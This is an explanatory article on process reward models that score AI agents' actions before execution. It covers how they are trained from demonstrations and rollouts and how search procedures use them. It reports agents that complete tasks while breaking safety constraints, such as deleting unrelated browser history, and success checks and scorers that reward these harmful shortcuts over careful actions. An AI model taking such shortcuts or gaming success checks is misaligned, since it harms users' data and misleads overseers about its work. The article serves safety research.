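# Process reward models that score an agent's actions before execution, and how their accuracy limits the safety of search

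## Agents, actions and models that score them

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by taking actions in an environment and observing the results. The environment can be a web browser, a set of software tools, a command line or a robot's surroundings. A model called the policy proposes the actions. In web and software agents, the policy is usually a large language model.

The simplest agent carries out whatever action its policy proposes. In a more careful design, the policy proposes several candidate actions, a second model scores each one before any is executed, and the agent carries out the one with the highest score. A second model trained to score individual steps of a task is called a process reward model (PRM). Good PRMs make agents more successful, but they also make mistakes, which can lead the agent to take the wrong action on a website, in a file system or with a robot arm.

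### The agent loop

Researchers mostly test web agents on self-hosted copies of shops, forums and classified-ad sites, where mistakes do no harm. A typical instruction, given in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024), is to find the cheapest red Toyota below $2,000.

The agent starts with that instruction and a first observation, such as a screenshot of the site's home page with a numbered list of its buttons and text fields. The policy proposes one of a few types of action: click an element, type into it, scroll, open an address, go back, or stop and give an answer. It might propose typing "red Toyota" into the search field. The browser executes the action, and the page of results that the site returns is the next observation. The policy might then propose sorting by price, and the loop continues until it proposes to stop. *VisualWebArena* (2024), the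 benchmark used in many of these experiments, defines the loop formally. At each time step *t*, the environment is in a state *s*, and the agent receives an observation *o* and issues an action *a*. A transition function maps the state and the action to a new state, and the agent receives a new observation of it.

The observation is never the whole state. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that web agents in these tests see only the focused tab or a limited part of the page, and have to infer the rest from what they saw earlier. Some of the state never appears on any page, such as the entries in a site's database, which Koh and colleagues mention. On a real site, the hidden part might include whether the car has already sold, or whether a button marked "Continue" charges a saved card. Theorists call this setting a partially observable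 Markov decision process.

Partial observation matters for scoring because the model that scores the actions usually receives the same observations as the policy. The scoring model of Koh and colleagues, for instance, receives only the instruction and the screenshots so far. If the fact that makes an action dangerous is not on the screen, the scoring model has no more access to it than the policy does.

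Errors also compound, because each action changes what the agent faces next. Koh and colleagues note that an agent whose actions have led it into a bad state often cannot easily get out.

### From grading answers to grading steps

Process reward models (PRMs) come from work on mathematics, where a language model solves a word problem by writing out reasoning steps and then an answer. An outcome reward model learns from grades on the finished attempt, while a PRM learns from grades on the individual steps.

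Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, on grade-school problems. Both of their reward models scored every step but were trained on different labels. For the outcome model, the label on every step recorded whether the solution ended in the right answer. For the process model, human annotators marked the first major mistake in a solution; every step before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. The two kinds of supervision produced similar rates of wrong final answers. But among policies trained by reinforcement learning directly on final answers, even the best made at least one wrong step in around 12% of the solutions that reached the correct answer, compared with under 4% for the best process-based method. The outcome model's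 scores also agreed more closely with the step labels than with the outcome labels it had learned from, so the two kinds of model are less distinct in practice than their definitions suggest.

PRMs became well known the next year through OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), for which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to harder problems. Their PRM predicted the probability that each step was correct, and the product of those probabilities was the solution's score. When the PRM chose among many sampled solutions to each problem, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of a 500-problem test set. It beat both an outcome model and a majority vote over the answers, and its lead grew with the number of samples. In mathematics, then, sampling more candidates improved results when the scorer was well trained. Lightman and colleagues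 also cautioned that a system of this kind is "only as reliable as the reward model itself", which is true of later systems too.

Human labels are expensive, and later work replaced them. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), Math-Shepherd estimated the quality of a step from how often sampled continuations of it reached the correct answer. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) details how the method spread from mathematics to code, robotics and agents. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) names two PRMs, Web-Shepherd and AgentPRM, as examples of the move to agents.

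### Why agents need the score first

A mathematician or a model can write eight solutions to a problem and keep the best, with no effect on the outside world. In *WEB-SHEPHERD*, Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) contrast this with an agent that makes eight attempts to book a non-refundable flight. An outcome reward model could identify the best booking, but only after the user had bought all eight. Kim and colleagues conclude that on the web, the agent has to evaluate and choose each step before executing it.

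Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Harness*, study agents that type commands into a terminal, where installing the wrong package changes the machine for every later command, even if the policy could have produced a better command at the time. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, describes a further difficulty that does not arise in mathematics. Adding a line to a proof has a known result, but the result of an agent's action also depends on the environment's own, partly random behaviour, so the scorer has to judge the action when nobody can list in advance the states it might lead to.

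Kim and colleagues slightly overstate the ticket argument when they write that outcome models cannot be used to choose among attempts in web navigation at all. That is true only where attempts have lasting effects. In a test environment that researchers can copy or reset, an agent can make eight complete attempts and an outcome model can pick one. Kang and colleagues select among whole terminal sessions this way, for comparison. Many single web actions are harmless too. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) observe in *AgentPRM* that an agent that clicks the wrong link can usually press the back button. The ticket argument holds in full for live accounts and for actions that cannot be undone.

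The system of Kang and colleagues is typical. The policy produces *N* candidate commands from the same history, a scoring model picks one, and the machine executes it. The system discards the rest and samples a new set once the output comes back. The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) describes how robots can work in the same way, by generating candidate movements or short plans, scoring them, and executing the one with the highest score. The scorer can be a PRM, a general-purpose model with a suitable prompt, or a simulator that computes what a movement would do. The term "evaluator" covers all of these, and many papers use "verifier" to mean the same thing.

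### Correct, closer to the goal, or safe

The score for an agent's action is a single number that may estimate whether the action is correct, whether it brings the agent closer to its goal, or whether it is safe.

Mathematical PRMs estimated whether each step was correct. Among agents, correctness is easiest to apply to those that call software tools, because a tool call has a name and arguments that can be checked. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has 984 test cases, each containing the history so far, a correct call and a plausible but wrong one, and the evaluator has to tell which call is correct. The researchers still had to guard against treating a sampled call as wrong when it differed from the reference solution but was acceptable. Xi and colleagues argue that agent actions in general have no clear-cut correctness. For example, clicking through to a login page takes an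 agent away from the page where it is supposed to post a comment. The click is neither right nor wrong in itself, but it is useful because the agent can't post without logging in.

Xi and colleagues therefore score progress, and most PRMs for agents do likewise. The standard quantity comes from reinforcement learning, where it is known as the action value:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected reward at the end of the task if the agent takes action *a* in situation *s* and then follows its usual policy.

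When the reward is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, *Q* is the probability of success after taking the action. Choudhury defines an agent PRM as an estimate of *Q*. Xi and colleagues train theirs to estimate *Q* and also to track how much it changes from one step to the next, so that the trip to the login page earns credit for raising the probability of success. Web-Shepherd instead generates a checklist of subgoals from the instruction. It scores each item as the probability that it is done plus half the probability that it is in progress, then averages the scores.

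None of these formulas has a term for harm. This is a little odd for Web-Shepherd, since the argument for building it was about nonrefundable tickets. Its score reflects how much of the checklist an action completes, so an action that completes an item gets credit even if it harms the user.

Safety needs its own label. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue et al., 2026) trains a separate model that reads the user's request, the history and a proposed tool call, and rates the call safe, controversial or unsafe before it runs. It mainly addresses malicious users and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read. Ordinary requests can also lead to harm without an attacker. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) studies such requests on a desktop computer, and counts an action as unsafe if it would cause or enable a consequential side effect that the task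 does not require, such as deleting other data or acting on the wrong target.

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan built 45 tasks in which an agent can reach the user's goal with or without breaking a safety constraint. In one, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, and the researchers have added entries from other sites to the browser's history. The agent can delete only the YouTube entries, or it can delete unrelated history too, which also satisfies the request but loses records the user never mentioned. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, reached the stated goal in every run but broke at least one safety constraint in 37.8% of them.

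This agent passed every one of the original success checks. A PRM trained on the results of those checks would get no signal to rank the careful deletion above the careless one. It might well rank the careful deletion lower, because the unsafe shortcut in these tasks often took less effort. The success checks in common benchmarks can cause this problem. *WebArena* (2023), for example, describes a check for a shopping task that verifies whether the agent has placed an order. Such a check misses anything else the agent did unless its designer included a test for it.

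Some evaluators estimate progress and safety separately and then combine them. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated robot arm, weighting the two equally. Separate estimates make both quantities visible, but someone still has to choose how much progress should outweigh a predicted violation.

### More candidates, more or less safety

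The safety of search is the rate at which the actions an agent selects break constraints or cause lasting harm, with a lower rate meaning safer search. Harmful actions that the policy proposes don't count toward this rate if the evaluator keeps them from being executed. An action can break a constraint without causing lasting harm, or the reverse. For example, a robot that brushes against a forbidden object breaks a constraint but may damage nothing, while a payment to the wrong person may be irreversible without breaking any written rule.

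The violation rate means little by itself, because an agent that does nothing violates no constraints. Khattar and colleagues therefore also report safe task completion, which requires the robot to finish the task without breaking any constraint during the episode.

Considering more candidate actions can make an agent safer or less safe, depending on how accurately the evaluator scores them. Suppose the policy draws its proposals independently and one in a hundred is an excellent action, both useful and harmless. The chance that the agent has at least one excellent action to choose from is 1% with one proposal, about 10% with 10 and about 53% with 75. An evaluator that recognises the excellent action will pick it, and the agent improves. But suppose instead that one proposal in a hundred is a harmful action to which the evaluator mistakenly gives a very high score. With 75 candidates, the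 chance that such an action is among them is also about 53%, and an agent that always takes the top-scoring action will take it.

Which effect is stronger depends on the evaluator. Kang and colleagues measured the evaluator's effect on task success by keeping one small policy fixed and changing only the model that chose among its commands. The policy alone succeeded in 50% of its runs. When the same small model chose from all eight candidates at each step, success was 51%. When OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol chose from lists of the same length, it was 68%. These figures measure only task completion, and an agent can complete its tasks while also doing harm, such as deleting someone's browsing history. Khattar and colleagues tested safety directly by introducing known errors into a robot's evaluator and counting violations as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 75.

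## How a model learns to score an action

A PRM learns from labeled actions, but agents' environments rarely supply the labels. A test website can check whether a finished task succeeded, but not which of twenty clicks helped. *StainFlow* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, notes that a useful action may show its benefit only later, and that redundant actions also occur in successful attempts. Researchers therefore create step labels from human demonstrations, further attempts at the task or another language model's judgments, and what the score measures depends on which source they use.

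Some PRMs for agents cannot score an action before it is executed. The StainFlow model assigns credit after reading a completed attempt, and the scoring model in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) checks how the screen changed after the action. This works for training a policy, but an evaluator that scores an action before execution has only the instruction, the history, the current page and the proposed action as input.

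### Learning from a person's clicks

Web-Shepherd learned from human demonstrations. Kim and colleagues had annotators write tasks for 50 websites and carry them out in a browser that recorded each step, which yielded 851 tasks. The person's action at each step became the "chosen" action. For the "rejected" actions, the researchers sampled actions from several language models at the same step and kept up to five that differed from the person's. The dataset has 9,473 chosen actions and 30,960 rejected ones. The researchers describe it as 40,000 preference pairs, but that figure looks like the sum of the two, and the number of pairs is probably nearer 31,000.

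A high score from a model trained this way means that the action resembles what a competent person did in a similar situation. But a different action can also be right, such as typing "Sony Camera" straight into a search box that the person clicked on first. Kim and colleagues wrote rules to remove such cases from the rejected actions, but acknowledge that the rules "cannot guarantee correctness in all cases". They also checked the rejected actions in their benchmark by hand, but describe no such check for the training data. The rejected actions also contain more clicks and fewer scrolls than the chosen ones, so a model could learn to give clicks lower scores even when they are correct.

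*PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of computer-use agents, points out that expert demonstrations also seldom include the bad states that a weaker agent reaches, such as a website that has stopped responding. A PRM trained on these demonstrations therefore has the least training data for situations in which the agent is already in trouble.

Web-Shepherd does not compare an action with a demonstration directly. It scores the action against its checklist of subgoals, which it learned to write from checklists that GPT-4o had produced with the instruction and the person's steps in front of it. The items are deliberately coarse: applying filter A and then filter B becomes a single item, "filtering", so that a different order of steps still counts. For each proposed action, Web-Shepherd then writes a short piece of feedback and a verdict on every item. The training objective is the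 ordinary one for language models, which raises the probability of each word of the feedback and the verdicts given the words before it. At run time, the score comes from the probabilities of the verdicts "Yes" and "In Progress":

*r*(*o*, *a*) = (1/*L*) × Σ [*P*(Yes) + 0.5 × *P*(In Progress)]

Here *o* is the current observation, *a* is the proposed action, *L* is the number of checklist items, and the sum runs over the items. The model generates five outputs for each action, and the final score averages over them.

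Suppose the agent looking for the cheapest red Toyota below $2,000 is viewing a page of search results. The policy proposes two clicks, one on "Price: low to high" and one on the first car in the list. The scores might be as follows, using invented probabilities.

| Checklist item | Click "Price: low to high" | Click the first car |
|---|---|---|
| Search for red Toyotas | 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.97 | 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.97 |
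| Limit results to under $2,000 | 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Sort by price | 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.88 | 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.05 |
| Open the cheapest matching car | 0.00 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15 | 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.50 |
| Average | 0.525 | 0.405 |

The agent sorts the list, which is the better move. But the result depends heavily on the checklist. Without the item about sorting, the averages would be 0.41 for sorting and 0.52 for opening the first car, and the agent would open a car that may not be the cheapest. Kim and colleagues list faulty checklists among the three most frequent sources of error in the cases they studied. One checklist, for example, had an item about filtering on a site that has no filter. Another frequent error was a low score for a scroll that would have revealed the needed information. Other systems have adopted the method, including *WebOperator*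 (2025), a search system for web agents that ranks its candidate actions with the same kind of checklist.

Choudhury's InversePRM learns from demonstrations without a checklist. The model learns to tell an expert's steps from the agent's own, with the expert's steps as positive examples and all of the agent's as negative ones. The method needs no success check, which helps where nobody has written one. However, it also treats the agent's good actions as negative examples, and the agent takes more good actions as it improves.

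### Learning from what happens next

The alternative to imitation is to let a policy continue from an action many times and count how often it finishes the task. Researchers call these continuations rollouts. The quantity they estimate is the action value from the previous section, which in full is

*Q*^π(*s*, *a*) = E_π[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …]

where E_π is the average over rollouts in which the policy π takes over after action *a*, *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on are the rewards at this step and the following ones, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

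Choudhury estimated it in ALFWorld, a text-based game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The policy played about 10,000 games in each round of training, with several attempts at the same task so that it would pass through the same situations repeatedly. The label for an action was the average return of all the attempts that included it. If ten attempts took that action in that situation and six succeeded, the label was 0.6, leaving discounting aside. The PRM then learned to predict the label by minimising the cross-entropy loss

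−[*Q̂* log *Q*(*s*, *a*) + (1 − *Q̂*) log(1 − *Q*(*s*, *a*))]

in which *Q̂* is the label and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the PRM's prediction. The loss is lowest when the two are equal.

These labels are noisy. With ten rollouts and a true success rate of 0.6, the standard error is about 0.15, too large to reliably distinguish the action from one with a true rate of 0.5. An action that appears in only one attempt gets a label of 0 or 1. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), automatic step labels can still be worse than labels from people or language models, although it helps to keep only the labels on which several methods agree.

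More rollouts reduce the noise, but the label still depends on the policy that finishes the task. Suppose the car site has an advanced search form with a dozen fields. A weak policy often fills it in wrongly, and succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts after opening it, compared with 5 of 10 if it pages through the ordinary results. A strong policy succeeds in 9 of 10 with the form and 6 of 10 without. Opening the form therefore gets a label of 0.2 from the weak policy's rollouts and 0.9 from the strong policy's. Both labels are correct for the policy that produced them, but opening the form is the better action only for the strong policy. Choudhury warns that a PRM can become less accurate as the policy diverges from the one that produced the rollouts, and retrains the PRM after every round. A developer who installs a new policy and keeps the old PRM creates the same mismatch.

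Using the evaluator to select actions creates a milder version of this problem even when the policy stays the same. The labels describe one action followed by the policy acting alone, but at run time the evaluator chooses the later actions as well. *Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) recognises this problem in its own system, SURE-Act, which chooses between asking the user, searching for information, making a reversible change and making an irreversible one. After the evaluator has proposed the same kind of action three times in a row, SURE-Act returns control to the policy for the rest of the task.

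Random rollouts spend much of their effort on hopeless branches. Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, use a search tree to direct the effort. Each node is a situation, and the algorithm repeats four stages:

1. Selection: starting from the root, it moves to the child with the highest value of *V* + *c*√(log *N*_parent / (1 + *N*)), where *V* is the child's estimated value, *N* its number of visits and *c* a constant. The second term favours children with few visits.
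2. Expansion: the policy proposes several next actions from the node it has reached, and the algorithm merges identical ones.
3. Simulation: the policy plays each new branch to the end several times, and the average outcome becomes the branch's first value.
4. Backpropagation: every node on the path back to the root averages the new values into its own. A node with value 0.4 after four visits that gains children worth 1.0 and 0.5 moves to (4 × 0.4 + 1.5) / 6, or about 0.52.

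Xia and colleagues discarded nodes with too few visits and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the values of the rest, minimising the squared error. Because the search returns most often to branches that look promising, better continuations count for more in a node's value, which is likely to be somewhat higher than the policy's success rate without search.

Their model also scores a situation, which includes the environment's response to the action. In the text games and test shops they used, the agent can try an action, read the response, and drop the branch if the score is low. On a live site, the agent would have to carry out the action before the model could score it.

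### Promise and progress

Xi and colleagues call the action value *Q* the "promise" of an action, and its change from one step to the next "progress":

progress = *Q*(*s*_t, *a*_t) − *Q*(*s*_{t−1}, *a*_{t−1})

In their login example, if the agent has a 30% chance of success before it clicks through to the login page and a 55% chance after, the click has a promise of 0.55 and progress of 0.25.

The formula treats the promise of the previous action as the chance of success just before the current one. This is correct only if the environment is deterministic, which the test environments are but live websites are not. In a real online shop, the last item might sell out between two clicks. The chance of success then drops, and the formula counts the drop against whatever action the agent took at that moment.

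The PRM has a single output, its estimate of promise. Its training loss adds the squared error in promise to the squared error in progress, which is the change in promise from the previous step. If *e*_t is the error in the promise of step *t*, the error in progress is *e*_t − *e*_{t−1}. The progress term therefore penalizes errors that vary from step to step, but not a constant error such as overrating every step of an attempt by 0.1. At run time, subtracting the previous step's promise would not change the ranking, because all the candidates share the same previous step. Progress therefore affects which action the agent takes only through training.

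Xi and colleagues also changed how the labels for promise are computed. In a common version of the rollout method, an action is labeled 1 if any of its rollouts succeeds and 0 otherwise. With 16 rollouts, the number they used for comparison, an action from which the policy succeeds only 10% of the time has an 81% chance of being labeled 1, and an action with a 50% success rate is labeled 1 almost every time. These labels therefore give the PRM little basis for scoring the second action higher.

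Xi and colleagues replace the rollout method with temporal-difference learning, which needs no extra rollouts from each step. The policy makes 16 complete attempts at each task. The last action of an attempt gets the real outcome as its target. An earlier action gets a target that combines the outcome with the PRM's own predictions for that step and the later ones. With their chosen setting and no discounting, the outcome has about 60% of the weight in the target for an action ten steps from the end, and the PRM's predictions have the rest. The rollout method used 1.9 times as many tokens as temporal-difference learning on a simulated shop and 2.8 times as many in a grid world.

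The drawback of this saving is that a PRM's mistakes enter the targets it learns from. These mistakes are a bias, so they don't average out as noise does. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), a paper on training scoring models for long tasks, gives a bound. If a model's scores can be off by as much as *B*, it may misrank two actions whose true values differ by 2*B* or less, however many rollouts the researchers collect.

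### Choosing between two tool calls

A PRM can also learn which of two actions is better without estimating how good either one is. In *ToolPRMBench*, Li and colleagues trained three versions of a small model called ToolPRM to do this for tool calls.

Li and colleagues produced the training pairs in two ways. In offline sampling, a model received a reference solution up to some step and proposed the next call. If its call differed in substance from the reference call, the two formed a pair, with the reference call labeled correct. In online sampling, a model attempted the whole task, and the researchers kept only the failures. A language model then found the first wrong step in each failed attempt and wrote a correction. Three other models voted on every pair to catch wrong labels, such as an acceptable call marked as wrong or a failure blamed on the wrong step. The researchers kept the pairs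 that all three models approved, discarded those that all three rejected, and had people check some of the rest. In a sample of 100 pairs that the models had checked, people agreed with the result for 96.

All three versions receive the history, the tool descriptions and the two calls in random order, so that the model can't learn to favour a position. They differ in training:

- ToolPRM-Base learns to output the number of the better call, 1 or 2. Its loss is −log *p*(*y*), where *y* is the right number.
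- ToolPRM-CoT learns to write out its reasoning *r* before the number. Its loss is −log *p*(*r*, *y*), and the reasoning that it imitates comes from the larger GPT-5-mini.
- ToolPRM-GRPO improves by reinforcement learning. It samples several lines of reasoning for each pair and gets a reward of 1 for those that end in the right number and 0 for the others.

The reasoning version learns to reproduce its teacher's arguments, including any bad ones. Reinforcement learning removes this dependence, but it rewards any reasoning that ends in the right answer, and with two options a guess is right half the time. Even so, the reinforcement-learning version was the only one whose advantage carried over to unfamiliar tools. *WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trains a PRM for web actions in a similar sequence. According to the authors' page, the PRM learned first from 9,642 examples of written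 reasoning and then from 18,921 pairs by reinforcement learning, which was meant to correct biases picked up from its teacher.

A model trained on pairs can also output numbers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Before Acting*, trained a PRM that estimates the probability of final success after each possible tool call. In their pilot study, the policy's preferred tool had a lower success rate than an alternative at 49% of the points where an agent could call one of several tools. Logs of past tasks contain few direct comparisons because an agent makes only one call at a time, so they combined three kinds of pairs: logged calls made in similar situations, continuations that a language model imagined, and paths through a simulator that runs no real tools. Their loss penalises errors in each value and, separately, errors in the difference between the two values in a pair.

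The simulator takes little compute, but its labels are crude. It samples each tool's success probability from near the average success rate across all the logs, and each transition's reliability from near how often agents made that transition. A sequence of calls that agents often make therefore looks reliable even if it works poorly. The researchers use the simulator's pairs mostly early in training and give more weight to the other two kinds later.

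### A number, a comparison or a written verdict

The methods described so far produce scores in different formats. Both PRMs called AgentPRM are scalar, meaning they give each candidate its own number. ToolPRM is pairwise, meaning it compares two candidates and chooses one. A generative PRM writes text before giving either a number or a choice. Web-Shepherd writes feedback that leads to a number, while ToolPRM-CoT reasons its way to a choice.

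An agent that scores each action can refuse to act when every candidate scores low, but only if a given score means the same thing across situations. He and colleagues asked two general models to approve or reject the actions of computer-use agents during training. GPT-5-mini approved about half of them, and the much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B approved more than 70%. The difference hardly mattered for training, which compares actions within a group and averages over many groups. He and colleagues point out that errors matter more when selecting actions at run time, because a single wrong preference can determine which action the agent executes.

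A model can learn from comparisons between actions, which don't require an absolute score for each one. Choudhury suggested that it may be easier to say which of two actions is better than to say how good one is, and tested this with the Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(*Q*(*s*, *a*₁) − *Q*(*s*, *a*₂)), where *a*₁ is the better action and σ turns any number into a probability. The results were about the same as with absolute labels, perhaps because the method has to discard every situation that the policy visited only once. Kim and colleagues found that the same kind of loss made Web-Shepherd worse, particularly on websites unlike those in its training data.

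The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the loss. Scores learned from it alone have no fixed zero, so they can't be used to tell whether all the candidates are bad. A pairwise model has the same limitation. If one call deletes the wrong folder and the other pays the wrong person, ToolPRM still picks one. Every pair in its training data contains a correct call, so training doesn't prepare it for cases where both are wrong.

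*WebArbiter* favors written verdicts, arguing that scalar scores are coarse and poorly grounded in what is on the page, and that checklists break when a site's layout or wording changes and often mislabel actions that only look correct. Writing also seems to improve the score itself, since Web-Shepherd became substantially less accurate when Kim and colleagues trained it without written feedback. A person can also read the text afterwards, although a plausible explanation doesn't guarantee a correct score.

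Some systems do not train a model to score actions. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), an off-the-shelf language model reads all the candidates and picks one. This avoids noisy labels, but what counts as best depends on the prompt and the model's earlier training.

### Why a harmful shortcut can score well

Even a PRM that estimates the chance of success perfectly can prefer a harmful action. Suppose the task is to clear a user's YouTube history. Deleting the right entries one by one might take six steps, while clearing the whole browser history might take two. If each step works 95% of the time, the careful route succeeds with probability 0.95⁶, or about 0.74, and the shortcut with probability 0.95², or about 0.90. Both routes pass the success check, so 0.90 is the correct label for the shortcut, and more rollouts would only bring the estimate closer to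 that value. Discounting widens the gap. With γ = 0.95, the labels become 0.57 for the careful route and 0.86 for the shortcut.

The simulator in *Choosing Before Acting* has the same tendency, because the value of a path is the product of the probabilities along it. If every tool works with probability 0.9 and every transition with 0.95, a path of two tools is worth 0.77. Adding a third tool that asks the user for confirmation lowers this to 0.66, even if asking would prevent a serious mistake.

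How much this matters in practice depends on how often successful attempts contain violations, and estimates vary widely. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-examined the successes of three models on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, and found violations in 27% to 78% of them. Their broad definition of a violation includes telling a customer something false about company policy as well as taking a forbidden action. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three models tested. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) reports a lower figure for AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents, where 71 of 570 successful training attempts contained a violation. In 26 of those 71, the forbidden call was the change the user had asked for.

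On the airline tasks of a later version of τ-bench, the same paper found violations in only 1 of 152 successful attempts in one set of runs and 10 of 189 in another. The success check for these tasks compares the whole final database with the expected one, so a forbidden change usually makes the task fail. A thorough check makes success a much better label, though it covers only what the database records. Even with this check, 17 of 98 successful attempts broke a rule in runs of another model without safeguards.

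In some tasks the label is backwards. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) presents office tasks in which the agent can reach the full goal only by acting on something it must leave alone, such as an unapproved payment. An agent that follows the rules does part of the work, stops and reports. The goal check fails that agent and passes one that breaks the rule. These tasks are deliberately extreme and don't show how common such conflicts are, but a PRM trained on their goal checks would learn to favour the violation.

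Demonstrations are less prone to this problem, because a careful annotator would delete only the YouTube entries, and the shortcut would end up among the rejected actions. This helps only if the annotators were careful, and only in situations similar to the ones they worked through.

A more direct remedy is to put harm into the label. Liu and colleagues did this for SURE-Act. They copied the state of the test environment at 1,036 decision points, tried every permitted kind of action in its own copy, let the policy finish, and recorded 3,115 outcomes. The value that their evaluator learns to predict is

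*Q* = *p*(success) − λ × cost − η × *p*(critical error)

where the cost covers things like extra questions to the user, and λ and η are weights that the designer chooses. A critical error means that the environment accepted an irreversible action without the required authorisation. Suppose that the shortcut succeeds with probability 0.90 but leads to a critical error 30% of the time, while the careful route succeeds with probability 0.74 and never does. At equal cost, the careful route scores higher once η exceeds about 0.53.

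However, critical errors are rare in the data. Only 218 of the outcomes began with an irreversible action, and about eight of those (3.7%) involved a critical error. Liu and colleagues also ran each action only once, and they prove that a ranking learned from single runs can differ from the ranking by true average. Suppose the shortcut is 0.1 better than the alternative in nine runs out of ten, because the user has one less question to answer, and 2 worse in the tenth, because it fails and causes a critical error. On average, the shortcut is 0.11 worse. But the ranking part of their loss is lowest when the evaluator scores the shortcut 0.1 higher, since that is the usual result. The other part of the loss, a squared error on each predicted outcome, pulls the scores back towards the average.

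## How the scores decide what the agent does

An evaluator only produces scores. A search procedure determines which candidate actions are scored, which ones the agent executes, and whether the agent can return to an earlier page to try something else. Some procedures score an action before the agent executes it on the site, while others have the agent execute it first and then score the result. In the second case, exploring can do harm even if the agent settles on a good plan.

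### Best-of-N selection

The simplest procedure is best-of-N selection, which Kang and colleagues used for terminal commands. At each step, the evaluator scores *N* proposals, and the agent executes only the one with the highest score. Exploring the other proposals does no harm, because the agent never executes them. The agent takes a harmful action only if the evaluator ranked it first.

An agent can choose an action without a scoring model. *cotomi Act* (Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser agent from the Japanese company NEC that usually samples up to five actions at each step and executes the most common one. Voting filters out occasional mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button, but not mistakes that the policy makes most of the time.

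"Best-of-N" can also mean choosing among whole attempts. In Xi and colleagues' version, the policy completes *N* attempts at a task, and the PRM's score for the last step of each determines which one counts. By then the agent has executed every action in all *N* attempts, which is the same problem as in the example of the eight non-refundable flights. Choosing among whole attempts also worked less well than tree search when Koh and colleagues compared the two on 200 VisualWebArena tasks. Its success rate levelled off at about 30% after seven attempts, while their tree search reached 37.0%. The agent with neither method succeeded on 24.5% of tasks.

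### Beam search

Beam search keeps several branches open at once. In the version that Xi and colleagues use, each round goes as follows:

1. The policy proposes *M* actions for every open branch.
2. The PRM scores all of them.
3. The search keeps the *N* highest-scoring actions across all branches and drops the others.
4. The agent executes each kept action in its own branch and reads the page that results.

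When all the branches have ended, the search returns the one with the highest final score. With four branches and four proposals for each, the PRM scores 16 actions per round and the agent executes four. Each branch needs its own copy of the environment, because otherwise an item that one branch adds to the shopping basket would appear in the other three. A simulated shop can supply these copies, but on a live account each of the four branches could place a real order.

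In a simulated shop, a small policy guided by Xi and colleagues' PRM succeeded in 61.0% of tasks when the search used two branches with two proposals each, and in 76.0% when it used eight branches with eight proposals each. When an outcome reward model guided an even smaller policy, the same increase in branches and proposals lowered success from 19.5% to 8.0%.

### Best-first search

Beam search permanently drops all but the few highest-scoring options. Best-first search keeps unexplored options in a queue and always takes the highest-scoring one next, wherever it is in the tree, so the agent can abandon a branch and resume from a page it left ten steps ago.

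Koh and colleagues introduced this kind of search to realistic web tasks in 2024. Their queue contains pages:

1. The search takes the page with the highest priority from the queue.
2. The evaluator, a prompted GPT-4o, judges whether the page completes the task (1 point), is on the way to completing it (0.5) or neither (0). It does this 20 times, and the average is the page's score.
3. If the score passes a threshold, or the search has scored 20 pages, the agent goes to the best page found so far.
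4. Otherwise the policy proposes up to five actions. The agent executes every one of them and adds the resulting pages to the queue, with the score of the page they came from as their priority.

The agent moves from one branch to another by resetting the whole website and replaying the actions that led to the target page. Using the browser's back button instead can lose the scroll position and any text already typed.

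Like the model of Xia and colleagues, this evaluator can score an action only after the agent has executed it. As the algorithm is written, a single search can execute nearly 100 actions, not counting the replays. Suppose the agent looking for a red Toyota is on a car's page, and one of its five proposed actions is to send the seller an offer. The agent sends the offer before the evaluator judges the result. The reset erases the offer if the site is a test copy, but a real seller would already have received it. Koh and colleagues acknowledge this problem and write that real deployments would have to exclude such actions from the search.

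Their search raised a GPT-4o agent's success from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena and from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena.

The evaluator can also score proposed actions before they are executed, instead of scoring the resulting pages. The queue can then hold unexecuted actions, and the agent executes only the one it takes from the queue. WebOperator works this way.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Best-first search follows the best score so far, which is a problem if an early score was wrong. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) also gives weight to actions it has rarely tried. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces MCTS to computer Go, and *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023) adapted it to language agents. MCTS repeats the four stages that Xia and colleagues used to produce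 training labels: selection, expansion, simulation and backpropagation.

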